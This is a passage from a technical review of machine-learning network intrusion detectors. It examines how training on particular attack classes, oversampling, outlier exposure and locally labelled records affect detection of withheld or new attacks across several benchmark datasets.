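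The second experiment shows that detection of withheld attacks came mostly from training on similar attacks. The random forest caught 55.0% of category 2 after training on category 1 alone and 55.8% after training on all six other categories, so the other five added almost nothing. Attacks in both categories falsify the pressure reading. Categories 5 and 7 also helped each other, apparently because both use function codes that never occur in normal operation. Kus and colleagues conclude that the detectors mostly learned signatures of known attacks, not how the pipeline normally behaves.

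Of three attacks that report random pressure values, the one closest to normal was the most useful training example. Attacks 1.1 and 1.3 send impossible values, such as 0 or $6.9 \times 10^{31}$, while 1.2 mostly stays within the normal range, with values such as 7.52. All three detectors caught far less of 1.2 when it was missing from training, even though 1.1 and 1.3 were included. But a random forest trained on 1.2 alone also caught many of the other false readings. A detector that has learned to recognise false values inside the normal range can apparently also recognise those outside it, but not the reverse.

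Gains measured one class at a time can also be misleading. Withholding single attacks from category 4 often reduced detection only slightly, while withholding the whole category eliminated almost all of it, because several of its attacks come in similar pairs. Suppose a detector catches 95% of two similar attacks if it trains on either one, and 5% if it trains on neither. Each attack then has a measured gain of zero, but dropping both from training would lower detection of each by 90 percentage points. Similar attacks need to be withheld together to measure their contribution.

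These results come from one small system and three detectors. Kus and colleagues tried to include more detectors. They asked four research teams for code but received none, and their own reimplementations did not reproduce the published results.

### Resemblance to benign traffic matters more than rarity

The rarest families in UNSW-NB15 do not have the largest gains. The table combines Alalawi's recall figures with the number of records per family in the full dataset, which Lotfi and Lotfi (2025) list in *A Comprehensive Study of Supervised Machine Learning Models for Zero-Day Attack Detection*.

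| Family | Records | AUROC against benign | Gain in recall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worms | 174 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Shellcode | 1,511 | 0.998 | 0 |
| Backdoor | 2,329 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Reconnaissance | 13,987 | 0.999 | 0 |
| DoS | 16,353 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Fuzzers | 24,246 | 0.942 | 50 |
| Exploits | 44,525 | 0.998 | 1 |

Training on Fuzzers gained 50 points, while training on Worms gained nothing, even though Fuzzers are 139 times as common. Fuzzers are also the hardest family to separate from benign traffic. An operator who devoted the labelling effort to the rarest families here would have wasted most of it.

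Only one family showed a large gain, so this cannot establish a general rule. Zaro's tree detectors gained almost nothing from training on DoS and DDoS, the two largest families, and often gained a lot from smaller ones. But DoS and DDoS resemble each other, so training on one probably helped the detectors catch the other when it was missing from the training data. By contrast, the neural networks gained about 96 points from DoS, the largest family.

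Resemblance to benign traffic also limits what training can achieve. If an attack were identical to benign traffic in every feature, training on examples of it would not help. The largest gains should therefore come from attacks that a detector trained on other attacks labels as benign, but that have some distinguishing feature it could learn.

### A dozen examples

Some classes have too few examples to measure the gain reliably. CIC-IDS2017 has 11 Heartbleed flows and 36 infiltration flows, so Zaro left both classes out. Souza and colleagues included them and used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. In each round, their classifiers trained on about nine Heartbleed flows and were tested on about two.

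| Classifier | F1 on Heartbleed | F1 on infiltration |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-based classifier | 0.800 ± 0.160 | 0.347 ± 0.171 |
| Decision tree | 0.055 ± 0.029 | 0.018 ± 0.007 |
| SVM | 0.302 ± 0.345 | 0.069 ± 0.019 |
| Neural network | 0.336 ± 0.191 | 0.067 ± 0.038 |

Most of these F1 scores are very low, but they do not show that the classifiers missed the attacks, because false alarms also lower F1. Each test set had about 566,000 flows. If the decision tree found both Heartbleed flows but also gave that label to 70 other flows, its F1 would be 4/(4 + 70), or 0.054, even though it mislabeled only about one flow in 8,000 this way. The energy-based classifier had an F1 of 0.347 on infiltration but a recall of around 0.90. F1 is too sensitive to false alarms here to replace recall in the gain formula.

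Small test sets also leave recall uncertain. If a detector misses all $n$ test flows, and the flows are independent, the 95% upper limit on its true recall is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. This limit is 78% for two flows and 24% for 11. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* reports a zero detection rate for withheld infiltration traffic, but this is very weak evidence because it is based on only two flows.

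A classifier can learn a rare class from a few examples. Van de Bijl and colleagues used a version of CIC-IDS2017 with only 12 SQL injection requests, which enter database commands into a form. A random forest trained on most of them had an average F1 of 0.88 on the rest. When SQL injection was missing from training, the forest's best F1 on it was zero, whichever other web attacks it had trained on. On the 2018 data, which had 57 SQL injection requests, the average F1 was 0.87 with SQL injection in training, and the best F1 without it was 0.32.

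This gain is about as large as possible, and it came from around ten training examples. So few may be enough because their features describe the requested web address, including its length and special characters, which an injected command is likely to affect. But each run had only two or three test requests, so the scores vary widely. Gaussian naive Bayes had a mean score of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.2236 over 20 runs, which is what 19 perfect scores and one zero would produce. The 12 requests may also be very similar, so success on them does not guarantee success on requests from another SQL injection tool.

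### Does more variety help with the next attack?

Adding a new class to the training data might also help the detector catch attacks that nobody has labelled yet, but the evidence is mixed. Van de Bijl and colleagues ran six tests on DoS and DDoS variants from 2017, and the best training combination never contained all five available attacks.

That result would be likely even if variety made no difference, so it isn't a strong argument against variety. Five attacks can form 31 combinations, and if all were equally good, the full set would score highest in only about one test in 31. A better comparison would be the average score for each number of training attacks.

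Kus and colleagues found that training on a variety of attacks helped some classifiers. The SVM and the BLSTM detected more of a given attack category when they trained on all seven categories than when they trained on that one alone. The random forest showed no such benefit.

The number of classes is also a crude measure of variety. Nougnanke, Blanc and Robert (2026), in *How Dataset Diversity Affects Generalization in ML-Based NIDS*, distinguish diversity within a class, diversity between classes and the shift from one environment to another. One of their measures is the Vendi Score. It starts from a matrix of the similarities between $n$ examples, divided by $n$, and uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of that matrix:

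$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The diversity of a class can be measured as its effective number of distinct examples, which is 1 for a thousand identical flows and 1,000 for a thousand flows with nothing in common. A class with many flows from one attack tool could therefore be less diverse than a much smaller class. Nougnanke and colleagues ran sixty experiments on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with controlled diversity and recommend considering diversity when choosing data, mainly to make evaluations more reliable.

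Training data with little diversity can also lead a detector to rely on shortcuts, which *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (2026) describes as features that happen to separate attacks from benign traffic in one dataset but are unreliable in others. Networks trained on such data did well on familiar traffic and poorly on traffic from other sources. Adding more flows from the same attack session would not remove a shortcut, because they would all contain it.

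Combining datasets from several networks is one way to add variety without new labelling. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes XeNIDS, a framework for this by Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti. The framework can extend the range of attacks a detector catches, but it can also expose problems that do not show up in tests on a single dataset. The same review cites detectors with near-perfect accuracy on one dataset that fell to chance level on others, so attacks borrowed from another network may not resemble the local version.

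### Oversampling and synthetic attacks

When a class has few examples, researchers often make more. The usual method, SMOTE, picks an example $x$, finds a near neighbour $x'$ from the same class, and places a synthetic example at a random point between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + u\,(x' - x), \qquad 0 \le u \le 1$$

This gives a rare class more weight in training and fills the gaps between its examples, but it cannot add a class that has no examples in the training data.

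Lotfi and Lotfi tested the method on half of UNSW-NB15. They withheld the four rarest attack types, Worms, Shellcode, Backdoor and Analysis, and used SMOTE to increase the attack examples in training from 50,506 to 927,641, to match the benign ones. The false-positive rates below are calculated from their precision and recall, because the published rates cannot be right. A detector that flagged 94% of benign traffic could not be 99% accurate on a test set that is 94% benign.

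| Detector | Recall before (%) | Recall after (%) | False positives before (%) | False positives after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 83.1 | 94.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| XGBoost | 59.5 | 81.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Logistic regression | 45.0 | 68.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Decision tree | 65.7 | 59.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Neural network | 25.4 | 20.1 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

Recall and false positives rose together for three detectors and fell together for the other two. Moving the alarm threshold would also shift both in the same direction, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required synthetic examples. Comparing each detector with and without synthetic examples at equal false-positive rates would show this.

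The recall figures also cover all attacks, and only about 11% of those in the test set came from the withheld types. After oversampling, the random forest missed about 1,400 attacks, so it caught at least 48% of the 2,649 withheld records even if every miss was among them. Before oversampling, it missed about 4,100, so its recall on withheld attacks could have been anything from zero to 100%. The experiment therefore does not show that oversampling helped with unseen attacks.

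Lotfi and Lotfi report that logistic regression had a recall of 96% when the withheld attacks were grouped at the end of the test set, but no more than 69% after they shuffled the records. Logistic regression labels each record separately, so the order should make no difference. Something else must have changed between the runs, which is a further reason for caution.

Hybrids of known attacks are much easier to detect than new families, so they are a poor substitute for them in testing. Zaro created hybrids by averaging flows from two known families, with between 30% and 70% of each. The random forest detected 94.8% of the hybrids but only 76.2% of attacks from withheld families, while the FT-Transformer detected 70.6% and 22.8%. Zaro did not train on the hybrids, but they would probably be a poor substitute in training too.

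Averaging two flows can create an impossible one. If one flow carries 100 bytes in one second and another carries 1,000 bytes in two seconds, their rates are 100 and 500 bytes per second. Averaging each feature gives 550 bytes, 1.5 seconds and 300 bytes per second, but 550 bytes in 1.5 seconds is about 367 bytes per second. When Zaro checked eight such relationships, on average between 74% and 93% of altered or mixed flows broke one. Training on these flows could teach a detector to look for arithmetic errors that no real attack contains.

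### Borrowed outliers

Outlier exposure trains a classifier on extra inputs that belong to none of its classes. As *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) explains, the classifier learns to label ordinary examples correctly and to give the extra inputs the same probability for every class. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{known}}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{outliers}}\left[\ell(f(x), U)\right]$$

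where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, $U$ gives every class the same probability and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. In a detector with a benign class and seven attack classes, a successfully treated outlier would get a benign probability of 12.5%. The attack classes would total 87.5%, so a detector that added them up would raise an alarm.

Developers can instead give the outliers a class of their own. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which compares methods on photographs of plant diseases, treats this as a kind of upper bound on what is possible when the developer has identified and labelled the outliers in advance. It calls having those labels a demanding assumption, and the assumption rarely holds for new attacks.

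The choice of outliers matters greatly. *RODEO* (2025) compares several sources of outliers on image datasets. For handwritten digits, the detection score out of 100 was 60.1 with random noise, 90.0 with a large collection of everyday photographs and 99.4 with outliers adapted to the dataset. For head scans, the scores were 59.0, 61.8 and 87.3, so the photographs were almost no better than noise.

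*GAFD-CC* (2025) states that training on unrepresentative outliers can bias a classifier towards the kinds it has seen, and *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024) reports that noisy outliers make detection worse. Synthetic outliers avoid the need to collect real ones, but *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes making them both diverse and representative as a key challenge.

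Network traffic poses an extra difficulty because harmless traffic can be unusual too. If the training outliers resemble a rare backup job, the detector may learn to flag that job. Using attacks from other datasets as outliers reduces this risk, but a two-class detector can train on those attacks directly as attack examples, without a special loss function.

### Labelled records from the new environment

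An operator can also label some of the traffic that the detector now receives. Alalawi used such records to recalibrate XGBoost, without retraining it, on the NSL-KDD test file, which contains new attack types. The method, isotonic regression, fits a step function that turns each class's old score into a new probability and never gives a higher score a lower probability.

With 100 labelled records, the calibration error fell from 0.206 to 0.047, and it did not improve steadily beyond about 500 records. The samples of 100 contained only four to eight of the 17 new attack types, so the method did not need examples of every type to reduce the overall error.

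Detecting particular attacks required more labels. With the full sample of 5,636 records, recall on remote-to-local attacks rose from 0.08 to 0.55 and recall on probes from 0.64 to 0.77. Recall on benign traffic fell from 0.97 to 0.95, so the false-positive rate rose from about 3% to 5%. Recall on the rarest class, in which an ordinary user gains administrator rights, rose from 0.10 to 0.18, but the standard deviation was 0.17, so the improvement could be due to chance.

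The same approach did not improve recall on withheld Fuzzers in UNSW-NB15, which fell from 0.40 to 0.34. XGBoost had trained on some remote-to-local attacks in NSL-KDD, so its scores probably contained information about that class that recalibration could use, but it had never trained on Fuzzers. In a two-class detector, isotonic regression cannot rank an attack above a benign flow that had a higher attack score, so it has much the same effect as changing the threshold.

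Even 100 records can take a lot of work to obtain. About 57% of the records in the NSL-KDD test file are attacks, so a sample of 100 contains about 57 attacks. On a network with a million benign flows and 500 attack flows a day, an analyst would have to label about 114,000 random flows to find 57 attacks. Reviewing only alerts would be quicker but would miss the attacks that the detector labels benign.

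Retraining on the labelled flows could teach the detector new features, but the result depends on the mix of labels. In *Network Flow Integration to Improve Generalization of Machine Learning-Based IDS*, Santos and Miani trained XGBoost on one of three datasets and tested it on another, after replacing 20% to 80% of the training flows of a given kind with flows from the test dataset.

Adding only benign flows, the easiest kind to collect, made detection worse. For a detector trained on CIC-IDS2017 and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, recall on attacks fell from 50.3% to zero. The false-positive rate also fell to zero, because the detector labelled everything benign. Recall also ended at zero in the other five dataset pairings, where it had started below 9%.

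Santos and Miani attribute this to benign and attack traffic becoming harder to separate. But the AUROC rose sharply in some pairings, for example from 0.65 to about 0.95 for a detector trained on CIC-IDS2017 and tested on UNSW-NB15, so attacks still tended to score higher than benign flows. Another explanation is that XGBoost learned to associate the new network itself with the benign label, because every training flow from that network was benign. In that case, a lower threshold might have caught many of the attacks.

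Adding only DoS and DDoS flows from the new network greatly improved recall on those attacks. In some pairings it also raised the false-positive rate and made the detector worse at recognising the other attacks. As on the gas pipeline, the detector improved mainly on the attacks it was trained on.
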